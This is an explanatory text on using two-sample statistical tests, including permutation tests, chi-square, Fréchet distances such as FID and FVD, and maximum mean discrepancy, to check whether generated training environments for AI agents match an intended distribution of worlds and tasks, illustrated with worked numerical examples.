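# Two-sample tests for checking generated worlds against an intended task distribution

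## What is compared, and what a two-sample test decides

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations could have come from the same distribution. Medical researchers use such tests to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and engineers use them to compare production batches. Developers can also apply them to the artificial worlds in which they train AI agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings, take actions and receive feedback. Software now generates many of these worlds, and a developer who has planned a particular mix of places and tasks needs to check whether the generated worlds match it.

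### World generators

A world generator is a program or model that produces interactive environments in which agents act and train. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish two families in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. A programmatic generator is ordinary code that draws a random setting, which fixes the layout, objects, goals and constraints, and builds a runnable environment from it. A generative world model is a neural network that takes a prompt, such as a sentence describing a place, and produces a matching environment. Programmatic generators are easier to control and verify, since unit tests can confirm that their rules work, but generative world models produce a wider range of worlds.

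*AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a programmatic system. It expands a theme into a description of goals, rules and reward conditions. Coding agents then write the environment, a level generator and a validator, and repair the code until it runs. One environment costs $4.12 on average. Google DeepMind announced a learned generator, Genie 4, on October 27, 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as real-time interactive simulation with sound. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, and DeepMind's intended uses include training environments for robots and agents. DeepMind had already used the previous version, Genie 3, to make worlds for SIMA, an agent that pursues goals by sending navigation actions, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie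 3* (2025).

Researchers often call such systems world models, a term that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes as surprisingly ambiguous. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, defines a world model as estimates of the dynamics (what follows from each action), the rewards, and the distribution of tasks that arise in the real world. Yang argues that work on learned models often overlooks the task distribution, although it makes a world model "a generator of curriculum". An agent could train with accurate dynamics and rewards and still spend most of its time on the wrong tasks.

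There are too many of these worlds for people to review them all. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites daVinci-Env, a project with more than 45,000 environments built from over 10,000 code repositories. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need 7,500 hours to go through them once, or more than three and a half working years. Developers have reason to build so many, because in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), agents generally did better on two benchmarks as the number of recreated websites in their training rose. Building worlds also takes little human labour. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), software agents write and refine mock applications with no manual step, and a single mock mailbox can start with an empty inbox, threads about a project deadline or a large backlog. People can still inspect a sample. For *POSEIDON* (2026), which turns code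 repositories into environments for scientific agents, human auditors drew 600 of the environments that had passed automatic checks.

### The intended and the generated distribution

Suppose a company is training a robot for homes and workplaces. Its designers want 50% of the training worlds to be homes, 30% offices and 20% warehouses, and 10% of all worlds to be dark, because the robot will sometimes work at night. This mix is the intended distribution, P, which describes the worlds and tasks the designers want and how often each should appear. The generated distribution, Q, is the mix the generator produces.

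P and Q describe how often each kind of world occurs, and the designers can observe them only through samples. The 500 worlds that the generator made last night are a sample from Q. A reference sample is a finite set of worlds that the designers assume came from P, such as 500 scans of customers' buildings collected in the right proportions.

The intended mix covers tasks as well as places. Zhang, Kong and colleagues define an environment as an executable set of rules that specify which actions are available, how the world changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within those rules, together with constraints, starting conditions and a check for success. Each environment has its own distribution of tasks, so a generator can get either the mix of environments or the mix of tasks wrong. For example, it might generate homes, offices and warehouses at the planned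 rates but ask the robot to fetch a cup in nine out of ten homes.

Most tests treat the worlds on each side as independent random draws, so it matters how people pick them. The *POSEIDON* auditors sampled by discipline, task type and difficulty, in proportion to the whole collection, but took at least ten environments from every combination of discipline and task type that occurred. This minimum ensures that auditors look at rare kinds of environment, but it over-represents them wherever it applies, so anyone estimating the mix of the full collection from the 600 sampled environments would have to reweight them first.

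### Checking each world and checking the mix

Most published quality control examines worlds one at a time. Zhang, Peng and colleagues check each environment in three steps. First, a simple agent plays it briefly, and the pipeline removes it if it crashes or hangs. Validators then confirm that the level generator produces levels with, among other things, a reachable goal. Finally, two agents play the environment, one using a stronger language model than the other. If the weaker agent consistently earns more reward, the pipeline discards the environment because its reward is close to random. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) applies similar checks to generated websites, recording defects, feasible tasks, human success rates and violations of the site's internal state.

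A collection can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong mix, and the checks may even cause the error. Suppose the robot company's generator produces 1,000 worlds in the intended proportions, with 500 homes, 300 offices and 200 warehouses. 90% of the homes and offices pass verification, but only 45% of the warehouses do, because their long shelving runs tend to block the robot's path. The designers keep 450 homes, 270 offices and 90 warehouses. Warehouses now make up 11% of the training set instead of 20%, although no individual world in it is faulty.

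Filtering on this scale does happen. Zhang, Peng and colleagues started from 100 themes, kept 65 environments after verification and then picked 36 by hand for their dataset, looking for varied rules and dropping environments that were too easy or too hard. They report that 18 of the 36 give a single reward at the end and 18 give rewards that accumulate. The agent observes everything relevant in 15 and not in the other 21. The descriptions match the rules in 28 and deliberately mislead in 8. They call this coverage balanced, but testing that would require target shares as well as counts. A person can balance 36 environments by eye but could not do the same for 45,000.

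There is some evidence that the mix affects what agents learn. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the quality of individual environments, or sample-level quality, from the quality of the distribution. They assembled 200 visual environments and trained agents on growing numbers of environment types with a fixed computing budget. Performance fluctuated and at some sizes fell, though part of the effect may be that each type got less practice as the number grew. A second comparison was better controlled. Models trained on one environment each averaged 48.4, while one model trained on the mixture averaged 43.2, a drop of 10.7%. When the researchers replaced the images with text and kept the tasks the same, the drop was 1.3%. A subset of 30 environments, chosen to cover the abilities that the tasks require with little redundancy or conflict, beat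 the full pool. These results are compatible with the steady gains from adding recreated websites, where the additions were more of the same kind. Zhu, Jin and colleagues look for diversity and a sensible progression of difficulty in a distribution, and their experiments do not test whether it matches an intended mix.

The same gap is present in the most explicit proposal for reporting on whole collections. Zhang, Kong and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a suite of environments report on five criteria:

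- executability: whether environments run, survive interaction without crashing and replay identically from the same random seed;
- signals: how many environments have a checkable right answer, and whether rewards stay stable over repeated trials;
- coverage: how far the suite extends along interpretable axes such as the action interface or the dynamics;
- complexity: for example the length of the shortest solution and the number of useful actions at each step;
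- efficiency: throughput, cost per valid environment and cost per simulated step.

The paper's summary of existing suites lists Genie 3 as executable but not consistent, and as returning no reward. Checking even a single world from a learned generator may therefore require an external success test. Coverage comes closest to a comparison with P, but it concerns which kinds of world occur, not how often. For example, a suite of 9,800 homes, 100 offices and 100 warehouses covers all three kinds of site that the robot company wants.

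### The logic of the test

A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim that the test may reject, which here is usually that P and Q are the same distribution. The designers choose a statistic, a single number computed from both samples that tends to be large when the distributions differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Before looking at the data, the designers fix a threshold, commonly 0.05, and they reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. A p-value of 0.03 means that a generator with exactly the intended mix would yield a statistic at least this large in only 3% of comparisons. It does not mean that the generator has a 3% chance of being right.

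Computing a p-value requires knowing how the test statistic is distributed when P and Q are equal, and for worlds there is seldom a formula for this. A permutation test works without one by reassigning the labels "reference" and "generated" among the pooled samples. If P and Q are equal, every assignment is equally likely, so one can recompute the statistic under each and see how unusual the observed value is.

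The smallest useful case has three worlds on each side. Suppose the reference worlds have average brightness 0.58, 0.66 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the generated worlds have 0.22, 0.31 and 0.40. The designers suspect that the generator makes worlds too dark, so they use the reference mean minus the generated mean as their statistic, which is 0.65 − 0.31 = 0.34. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose which three of the six worlds to label as reference. Only the actual labelling, with the three brightest worlds as reference, gives a difference as large as 0.34, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

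The one-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.05, even if the generated worlds are pitch black, because the actual labelling always counts among the 20. Designers who require a p-value strictly below 0.05 can never reject with samples of this size. If they use the absolute difference instead of the signed one, the mirror-image labelling also scores 0.34 and the smallest possible p-value doubles to 0.10. The same holds for any distance that stays the same when two equal-sized samples swap labels.

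The smallest possible p-value drops quickly as samples grow, since four worlds a side allow 70 relabellings and ten a side allow 184,756. For larger samples, analysts draw relabellings at random. If b of B random shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001. The method assumes nothing about how brightness, or any other property, varies from world to world, but it does require worlds to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If 100 generated worlds come from only ten floor plans, worlds that share a plan resemble each other, and shuffling them singly tends to make p-values too small, so analysts should shuffle whole floor plans instead.

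A test can fail in two ways. It can reject a null hypothesis that is true, which is called a Type I error and can lead to repairs on a generator that was fine. When P and Q are equal, a valid test at threshold 0.05 makes this error at most 5% of the time. A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. The threshold alone does not guarantee high power, which also depends on the size of the difference and the number of worlds.

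Suppose designers want 20% of generated worlds to be warehouses, but their generator produces only 10%. They label 20 worlds and test whether the share is too low. Under the intended share, a sample of 20 contains no warehouses about 1.2% of the time and at most one about 6.9% of the time, so at the 0.05 threshold they can reject the intended share only if they find none. With a true share of 10%, that happens in 12% of samples, so they would miss the shortfall in roughly seven samples out of eight. If they label 100 worlds, they can reject on 13 warehouses or fewer, and the power rises to 88%.

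Failing to reject is weak evidence that two mixes match. Showing that they are close requires an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that they are too far apart. Rejection does not show that a difference matters, either. With 45,000 labelled worlds, a two-sample test would usually reject if the warehouse share were 20.5% instead of 20%, a difference few designers would care about.

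### Five forms that P can take

So far we have assumed that the designers have something to compare the generated worlds with. What they have varies a good deal, and the choice of test depends on it.

| What the designers hold | In the robot example | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of worlds | 500 scans of customers' buildings | Two-sample test of scans against generated worlds |
| A program with known parameters | A layout script that picks a home with probability 0.5 | Two-sample test with a reference sample of any size, or a direct check against the known probabilities |
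| Stated frequencies | 50% homes, 30% offices, 20% warehouses; 10% dark | Goodness-of-fit test on labelled worlds |
| A written description | "Mostly homes, some offices and warehouses, now and then in the dark" | Tests of separate claims derived from the text |
| A set of prompts | 200 requests such as "a dim warehouse with two forklifts" | Checks prompt by prompt, or a two-sample test with a reference sample from another source |

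A sample supports the broadest comparison, because a test can use anything the designers recorded about the worlds. Maximum mean discrepancy, for instance, compares average similarities within and between the two samples, and a classifier test checks whether a trained classifier can distinguish them. However, any flaw in the sample becomes a flaw in P. If only customers with tidy houses agreed to a scan, a generator that makes realistically cluttered homes will fail the test.

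A test is still useful when designers have a program for the intended distribution, because Q usually comes from either a learned model meant to replace the program or the program's own output after a verification step has removed some of it.

If the designers state the frequencies, no reference sample is needed, because the expected counts follow from them. Among 200 generated worlds, the robot company expects 100 homes, 60 offices and 40 warehouses. If it finds 112, 64 and 24, it can calculate the chi-square statistic by squaring each gap, dividing by the expected count and adding the results: 144/100 + 16/60 + 256/40 = 8.1. With three categories, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017. The test checks only the frequencies the designers wrote down. These don't specify whether the dark worlds are spread over all three sites or are all warehouses, so a generator could do either and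 pass.

A written description is even less specific. "Some" warehouses might mean 5% or 25%, so many distributions fit the text. The designers first have to decide what must be true of any acceptable Q, such as that homes are the most common site.

Prompts fix the generator's input but not its output. If 40 of 200 prompts specify a warehouse, the designers have requested a 20% share, but the actual share depends on how faithfully the generator follows its prompts. The generator also fills in whatever a prompt leaves out, so every "office" may come out bright and empty. If the designers ran the prompts through the generator to produce the reference sample, both samples would come from Q, and the test would reject only through Type I error, whatever was wrong with the generator.

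## Describing a world in a form that a test can use

A simulated warehouse consists of geometry, textures, physics and code, which a two-sample test cannot compare directly. The designers first have to turn each world into a record with a fixed format, such as a row of numbers. The test then compares these records, so it cannot detect any difference that they omit.

### What carries over from descriptions to worlds

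Let f be the procedure that turns a world into its description, and write f(P) for the distribution of descriptions when the worlds come from P. Two short arguments settle what a test on descriptions can establish:

- If P = Q, then f(P) = f(Q), because the same procedure applied to the same mix of worlds yields the same mix of descriptions. So if f(P) and f(Q) differ, P and Q differ too.
- If f(P) = f(Q), P and Q can still differ. Suppose f records only the type of site. A generator that makes 50% homes, 30% offices and 20% warehouses then has f(Q) = f(P), even if every one of its worlds is pitch dark.

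A rejection therefore applies to the worlds as well as their descriptions, but a failure to reject applies only to the descriptions, however many worlds are sampled.

A rejection is evidence that the two distributions of worlds differ only if the same f is applied to both samples. If the robot company photographs its customers' buildings with a phone but takes pictures of generated worlds straight from the renderer, the two sets will differ in sensor noise and compression even if the mix of sites is the same. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) cites earlier work in which resizing and JPEG compression alone moved a standard image score by about as much as the improvements that papers were claiming. A classifier can also easily use such artefacts to separate the samples. The procedure f can involve chance, for instance when an agent explores each world, as long as the same agent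 explores both samples in the same way.

A more detailed description leaves out less, but when the number of worlds is limited, adding features that do not differ between the generated and intended worlds makes it harder to detect the ones that do. A detailed description also includes properties that the designers never meant to control, so a test may reject because the generated offices have blue carpets.

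### Parameters, layouts, images, text and behaviour

Suppose the company's generator produces the right share of each site and the right share of dark worlds, but all the dark worlds are warehouses, the warehouse aisles are too narrow for the robot, and the forklifts never move. Whether a test can detect each of these defects depends on how the worlds are described.

| Description | Dark worlds are all warehouses | Aisles are too narrow | Forklifts never move |
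|---|---|---|---|
| Generator parameters | Yes, if the script records site and lighting | Only if aisle width is a parameter | Only if forklift movement is a parameter |
| Layout graph | Only if rooms carry a lighting label | Yes, if connections carry a width | No |
| Image embedding | Probably | Unreliably | No |
| Video embedding | Probably | Unreliably | Depends on the embedding model |
| Text or code | Only if the text mentions light | Only if the code fixes dimensions | Rarely from text, sometimes from code |
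| Agent behaviour | Only if darkness changes what the agent does | Probably | Probably, if the agent's route crosses theirs |

Parameters are the easiest description to get when a script builds the worlds, because the script already contains values such as "lighting: dark" and "shelves: 14". These values are exact, but they describe the script's inputs rather than the resulting world, where fourteen shelves may leave a clear path or block the door. Parameters may also be available for only one of the two samples. A customer's building has none until someone measures it, and a learned generator may have only a prompt and a random seed.

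A layout graph represents rooms and objects as points, with links for relations such as "opens into" or "stands on". Designers can extract one from a scan or a generated world, so it suits comparisons of floor plans. It could reveal, for instance, if every generated home had its kitchen next to the front door. It omits surfaces, lighting and physics unless someone adds them as labels.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to an image, video or text, usually so that similar items get similar lists. Image and video embeddings need only pictures, which designers can take in any world from any source. These embeddings cover only what the camera recorded, so pictures taken from the doorway omit the back of the warehouse. They also depend on the data that the embedding model learned from. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, criticizes two common embedding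 models because they learned from natural images and lack the knowledge needed to judge anatomy and disease. A model that learned from internet photographs may give nearly the same numbers to an aisle 60 cm wide and one 90 cm wide, although the robot fits through only the wider one.

Text is convenient when a language model writes the tasks, because each task comes with a description that a text model can embed. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared text with physical interactions as ways to describe tasks from RoboGen, GenSim and BBSEA, three systems that generate robot simulations. For text, they measured variety by averaging each task's similarity to the other tasks, taking the negative logarithm and averaging over tasks. For interactions, they trained a model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action,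 and counted higher prediction error as more variety. RoboGen's tasks scored well on text, while those from GenSim and BBSEA scored better on interactions. Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that wording does not capture what an agent experiences in training. "Put the mug in the bin" and "put the stapler in the tray" read differently but require almost the same movements. Both measures describe how varied one collection is, so two collections could score equally and still contain quite different tasks.

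### Ability profiles

Zhu and colleagues, whose 30 selected environments outperformed their full pool, describe an environment by the abilities that agents use in it. They collected 40 trajectories, records of what an agent observed and did, in each of their 200 environments. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, and the stronger Gemini-3-Flash each made four attempts at each of five instances, so the records contained both failures and successful strategies. GPT-5 then split the trajectories into abilities, short units of behaviour such as identifying the target's position, and merged those that differed only in wording. The researchers checked the results by hand and removed abilities with a frequency below 10%.

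GPT-5 also separated core abilities, which the task requires, from soft ones such as formatting an answer. An environment's profile lists its abilities, how often each occurs and how often one follows another. The 200 environments yielded 72 core abilities in total.

Zhu and colleagues argue that task descriptions and code are surface features that may not reflect the abilities an agent has to learn. To test this, they selected 30 training environments in several ways, trained Qwen3-VL-4B on each selection and measured its performance on 30 other environments. Performance improved over the untrained model by 2.8% with selection by embeddings of task descriptions, 19.5% with embeddings of code, and 40.3% with their own method, which uses ability profiles.

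The methods in this comparison differ in more than how they describe environments. The two embedding methods picked environments that were far apart. The profile method also penalised pairs of environments whose training updates pulled the model in opposite directions, which requires information that no profile contains. Without that penalty, its gain fell to 2.8%, no better than selection by task descriptions. The gain is also an average of relative changes on two types of task, and on one of them, multi-turn tasks, performance without the penalty was worse than before training. The experiment shows that the whole selection method works, but it is weaker evidence that ability profiles describe environments better than code does.

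Profiles are still attractive as data for a two-sample test, because they can reveal defects that no picture shows. The robot company could have the same agents attempt the same kinds of errand in reference and generated warehouses and record how often each ability occurs. If "waiting for a moving obstacle" turns up in a third of the reference trajectories and in none of the generated ones, the forklifts are a likely culprit. Three conditions apply:

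- The reference worlds have to be interactive. An agent cannot act in a photograph, and a static scan contains no moving forklifts, so the company would have to add them or drop that ability from the comparison.
- The agents have to be good enough. If they all get stuck at the loading door, their trajectories contain nothing about what lies behind it.
- The company has to pay for the runs. With 500 worlds on each side and 40 trajectories per world, it needs 40,000 trajectories, although the sample size for the test remains 500 worlds a side, because trajectories from one world are not independent.

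### Fréchet distances on embeddings

Researchers who compare generated images or videos with real ones usually use neither parameters nor profiles. They embed both sets, and then compute the Fréchet distance, which treats each set of embeddings as a sample from a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Let μ₁ and Σ₁ be the mean and covariance matrix of the reference embeddings, and μ₂ and Σ₂ those of the generated ones. The covariance matrix records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance is

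FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation, so the distance is zero when both the averages and the spreads agree.

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) applies this formula to images, using 2,048 numbers per image from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) applies it to clips, using 400 numbers per clip from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions. Developers of world generators use both. *SCOPE* (2026) reports FVD for a model that simulates first-person shooter games, and *ReactDrive* (2026) reports FID and FVD for a simulated driving world.

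Means and covariances leave out everything else about a distribution. Suppose 90% of the reference worlds have brightness 0.7 and 10% have brightness 0.1, so the mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.18. A generator that makes half its worlds at 0.46 and half at 0.82 has the same mean and standard deviation. The Fréchet distance on brightness is therefore zero, even though the generator never makes a world with brightness 0.1. *FLD+* (2024) gives a similar example in which a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians have an FID of zero.

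The formula captures the whole difference between Gaussian distributions, but embeddings are not Gaussian. In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024) ran three standard normality tests on I3D features from 11 video datasets, and every test rejected the Gaussian assumption for every dataset. The features formed clusters by dataset. A mix of homes, offices and warehouses would probably form clusters too, so the assumption is least plausible for the kind of distribution the robot company wants to check.

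FID has also drawn criticism for rising when individual images improve. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied an image generator that refines each picture in steps. With more steps, the images scored higher on a model of human preferences, but FID against a standard set of photographs rose. About two thirds of the increase lay along one direction in the embedding, which ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single object. The collection had drifted away from the reference mix. Lee and Kim conclude that FID is an unreliable measure of image quality, but its sensitivity to this drift is useful to a designer who wants to check a mix, since checks on individual worlds would miss it.

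### Scores without an error rate

A Fréchet distance, such as an FID of 14.6, does not come with a p-value or a threshold that limits the Type I error to 5%. Papers mostly use it to rank generators, with lower scores counting as better. Dufour and colleagues measured how much chance affects these rankings. They trained one image generator 25 times with the same recipe but different random seeds, and scored each trained version on ten separate sets of images. The scores ran from 33.59 to 35.69, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between trained versions and 0.14 between sets of images from the same version. They recommend treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. A company that tests one finished generator has to allow only for the variation between image sets, but if it wants to know whether a change to its training recipe improved the mix, it also has to allow for the variation between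 trained versions.

Small samples also bias the score upwards. Even if Q equals P exactly, the two sample means will differ a little by chance, and because the formula squares the difference, errors in either direction add to the distance. Errors in the covariance matrices add more, and each matrix has 2,098,176 distinct entries to estimate when there are 2,048 features. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, analysed the case in which the embeddings are Gaussian and the reference distribution is known. For d features and n samples, the bias of the usual estimate can be of order d²/n, while its variance is of order d/n + d²/n². If the company scores one version of its generator on 500 worlds and another on 5,000, the second will tend to look better even if the two are identical. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018),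 which introduced FVD, noted that different sample sizes had caused confusion over FID.

Using the same sample size for both versions does not fully solve the problem, because the bias depends on the distribution. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists and constructs cases in which the usual estimate reliably ranks two generators in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples. Corrections can reduce the bias, whose largest term is proportional to 1/n. One method splits the data into one third and two thirds, computes the score on each, and subtracts the smaller set's score from twice the larger set's score, which cancels the 1/n term exactly. Chen, Li and colleagues extend the idea, and one of their estimators is about as accurate with 10,000 images as the older correction is with 50,000. A company with 500 scans of customers' buildings still has far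 fewer than 10,000 samples.

Designers can get a proper test by using the Fréchet distance as the statistic in a permutation test. The reshuffled samples have the same sizes as the original ones, so their scores carry the same kind of bias and the Type I error stays under control. *Medical diffusion on a budget* (2023) suggests such a test after finding that the 95% interval for one variant of FID ran from 1.34 to 5.32 around an estimate of 2.87. The study did not run the test because it used FID mostly to guide parameter choices, which were confirmed by eye and with classification experiments. The test takes a lot of computation because every reshuffle repeats the whole matrix calculation. It would still have little power against differences that leave means and covariances unchanged, such as the missing dark worlds above.

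### Appearance and motion in video embeddings

FVD is supposed to cover both how a video looks and how things move in it. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* by damaging real videos in two ways. In one set, every frame of a clip had the same blur or warp. In the other, each frame had its own randomly drawn blur or warp, so the clip also flickered. FID on the separate frames differed by about 1% or less between the sets, confirming that the frames were equally damaged. The flicker raised FVD by only 3.6% on a dataset of faces, by 14% to 18% on four others and by 35.7% on time-lapse videos of the sky.

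In a second experiment, they generated 16,384 clips from each of several video models, froze every clip by repeating its first frame, and picked 2,048 frozen clips to make FVD as low as possible. The selection cut FVD by 32% to 55%. For one model on the sky dataset, the selected frozen clips scored 115.55, better than the 157.13 of the same model's ordinary moving clips. Filtering a large pool of generated worlds by FVD could therefore keep worlds that look right but in which nothing moves.

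The cause lies mainly in the embedding. I3D learned to name human actions, and it can often do so from the objects in view. If only one kind of clip in its training data contains a saxophone, the network can recognise "playing saxophone" without registering any movement. Ge and colleagues replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2, which learned by filling in missing parts of unlabelled videos. One version then reacted about five times as strongly to the flicker caused by warping, and selecting frozen clips lowered the scores by only 5% to 13%. Lee and Kim later reached a similar conclusion by splitting the distance into directions. For the clips that flickered through changing blur, ten directions associated with appearance carried 66% of the distance under I3D, and ten associated with flicker carried 27%. Under VideoMAE-v2 the shares were 18% and 61%. (The two sets of directions overlap, so the shares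 need not add up to 100%.)

Luo and colleagues propose JEDi, a replacement for FVD that changes both the embedding and the distance. Its embedding comes from V-JEPA, a network trained to predict hidden parts of videos, and its distance is maximum mean discrepancy, which does not assume Gaussian data. On a dataset of human actions, FVD needed 4,350 clips to settle within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips, while JEDi needed 700. JEDi also agreed better with human ratings, by 34% on average. Settling with fewer clips matters to designers who have only a few hundred reference worlds, though it does not guarantee high power.

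Other researchers keep FVD and add a second score for movement. The Fréchet video motion distance tracks points through each clip and computes their velocities and accelerations. The version in *Forecasting Motion in the Wild* (2026) sorts these into eight directions, gives faster movements more weight and applies the Fréchet formula to the resulting counts. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) reports the motion distance beside FVD because FVD is less sensitive to fine movement. In the robot example, this score could pick up the stationary forklifts, but it doesn't measure lighting directly. Like FVD, it relies on the Gaussian assumption and gives no error rate.

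Most of this evidence comes from non-interactive video models. In an interactive world, a video also depends on the actions taken during recording. *ReactDrive* computes FID and FVD on videos generated along routes that real cars had driven, so the scores do not cover what happens when the driver turns off the recorded route.

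## Maximum mean discrepancy

The Fréchet distance misses the absent dark worlds because it compares only means and covariances. Whenever two distributions differ, some function of a world has a different average under each. In the brightness example, one such function equals 1 for worlds with brightness below 0.2 and 0 for all others. Its average is 0.1 over the reference worlds and 0 over the generated ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two averages that any function in a chosen class can produce. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) built a two-sample test on MMD in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*.

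### From the largest gap to three averages

The definition is

MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of (E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(y)]),

where F is the class of functions, E_P is the average over worlds from P, and E_Q is the average over worlds from Q.

The class F must be neither too large nor too small. If it contained every function with values between 0 and 1, designers could pick the one that equals 1 on their 500 scanned buildings and 0 everywhere else. The gap between the two samples would then be 1 for any generator that does not copy the scans exactly, including a perfect one. If F contained only multiples of brightness, the gap would depend only on average brightness. Gretton and colleagues use smooth functions, which take similar values on similar worlds.

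A kernel defines what counts as similar. It takes two descriptions and returns a score, and the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−d²/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two descriptions and h is a number called the bandwidth. The score is 1 for identical descriptions, 0.61 for descriptions one bandwidth apart and 0.01 for descriptions three bandwidths apart.

Every kernel comes with a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums of kernel scores and their limits. Each function in the space has a length, written ‖f‖, and functions with sharp jumps or high peaks are long. F is the set of functions whose length is at most 1. The largest gap over this set has an exact formula, which takes four steps to derive:

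1. In this space, every world x has a counterpart φ(x). The inner product, a generalisation of the dot product, satisfies ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ = k(x, y) and ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ = f(x).
2. Let μ_P be the average of φ(x) over worlds from P, and μ_Q the same average for Q. Then E_P[f(x)] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, and the gap for a function f is ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩.
3. Among functions of length at most 1, this inner product is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. The maximum is the length of that difference, so MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.
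4. Squaring the length and replacing each inner product by a kernel score gives

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent worlds from P, and y and y′ are independent worlds from Q.

The squared MMD is therefore the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are equal, the three averages are the same, so the squared MMD is zero. We can calculate it without searching over functions or computing φ. The function that attains the maximum, called the witness function, also helps show where two distributions differ.

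The formula works for anything that has a kernel, not only lists of numbers. Gretton and colleagues used it for what they describe as the first two-sample tests on distributions of graphs. A designer could therefore apply it to building layout graphs without first converting them into embeddings.

### The estimator and its guarantee

With m reference worlds and n generated ones, Gretton and colleagues estimate the squared MMD by

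MMD²ᵤ = (1/(m(m−1))) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums run over pairs of different worlds (i ≠ j), and the third runs over all pairs of one reference world and one generated world. The first two exclude pairs of a world with itself because such pairs always score 1 and would inflate the similarity within each sample.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true squared MMD, whereas estimates of the Fréchet distance have a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. An individual estimate of squared MMD can be negative, and when P and Q are equal, the estimates scatter on both sides of zero.

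A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Gaussian kernels and Laplace kernels, exp(−d/h), are both characteristic. With such a kernel, the power of the test tends to 1 as the samples grow, for any difference between P and Q. This guarantee applies to the descriptions, not the worlds, and it doesn't specify how many samples are needed. Gretton and colleagues point out that no test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions.

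### A worked example

Suppose three reference homes have 1, 2 and 3 rooms, and three generated homes have 3, 4 and 5. With a bandwidth of 1, the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference in room counts. It equals 1 for d = 0, 0.6065 for d = 1, 0.1353 for d = 2, 0.0111 for d = 3 and 0.0003 for d = 4.

The three reference pairs differ by 1, 1 and 2 rooms, so their average similarity is about 0.4495. The generated pairs have the same differences and the same average. Of the nine pairs between the samples, one has d = 0, two have d = 1, three have d = 2, two have d = 3 and one has d = 4, for an average of 0.2935. The estimate is

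0.4495 + 0.4495 − 2 × 0.2935 = 0.312.

A permutation test checks whether 0.312 is unusually large. The table gives the estimate for each of the 20 ways to label three of the six homes as reference, at bandwidths of 1 and 2.

| Room counts in the two groups | Relabellings | Squared MMD, h = 1 | Squared MMD, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 and 3, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.386 | 0.035 |
| 1, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 0.386 | 0.035 |
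| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5 (the actual samples) | 4 | 0.312 | 0.388 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 3, 3, 5 | 2 | −0.062 | −0.010 |
| 1, 3, 3 and 2, 4, 5 | 2 | −0.062 | −0.010 |
| 1, 3, 5 and 2, 3, 4 | 4 | −0.287 | −0.181 |
| 1, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5 | 4 | −0.350 | −0.232 |

With h = 1, eight of the 20 relabellings score at least 0.312, so the p-value is 0.4. The test is far from rejecting, even though the generated homes have two more rooms on average and only one room count appears in both samples. The highest-scoring relabellings put the two three-room homes in the same group, because an identical pair has a similarity of 1, which raises the similarity within its group.

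Designers who suspected beforehand that the generated homes were too big could have tested the difference in means. Only two of the 20 relabellings give a difference of at least two rooms in that direction, so the p-value would be 0.1. MMD allows for every kind of difference, so it has less power than a targeted test when the only difference is a simple one. Its p-value falls quickly with more data. If the company looked at six homes on each side and found each of the original room counts twice, 16 of the 924 relabellings would score at least as high as the actual one, and the p-value would be 0.017.

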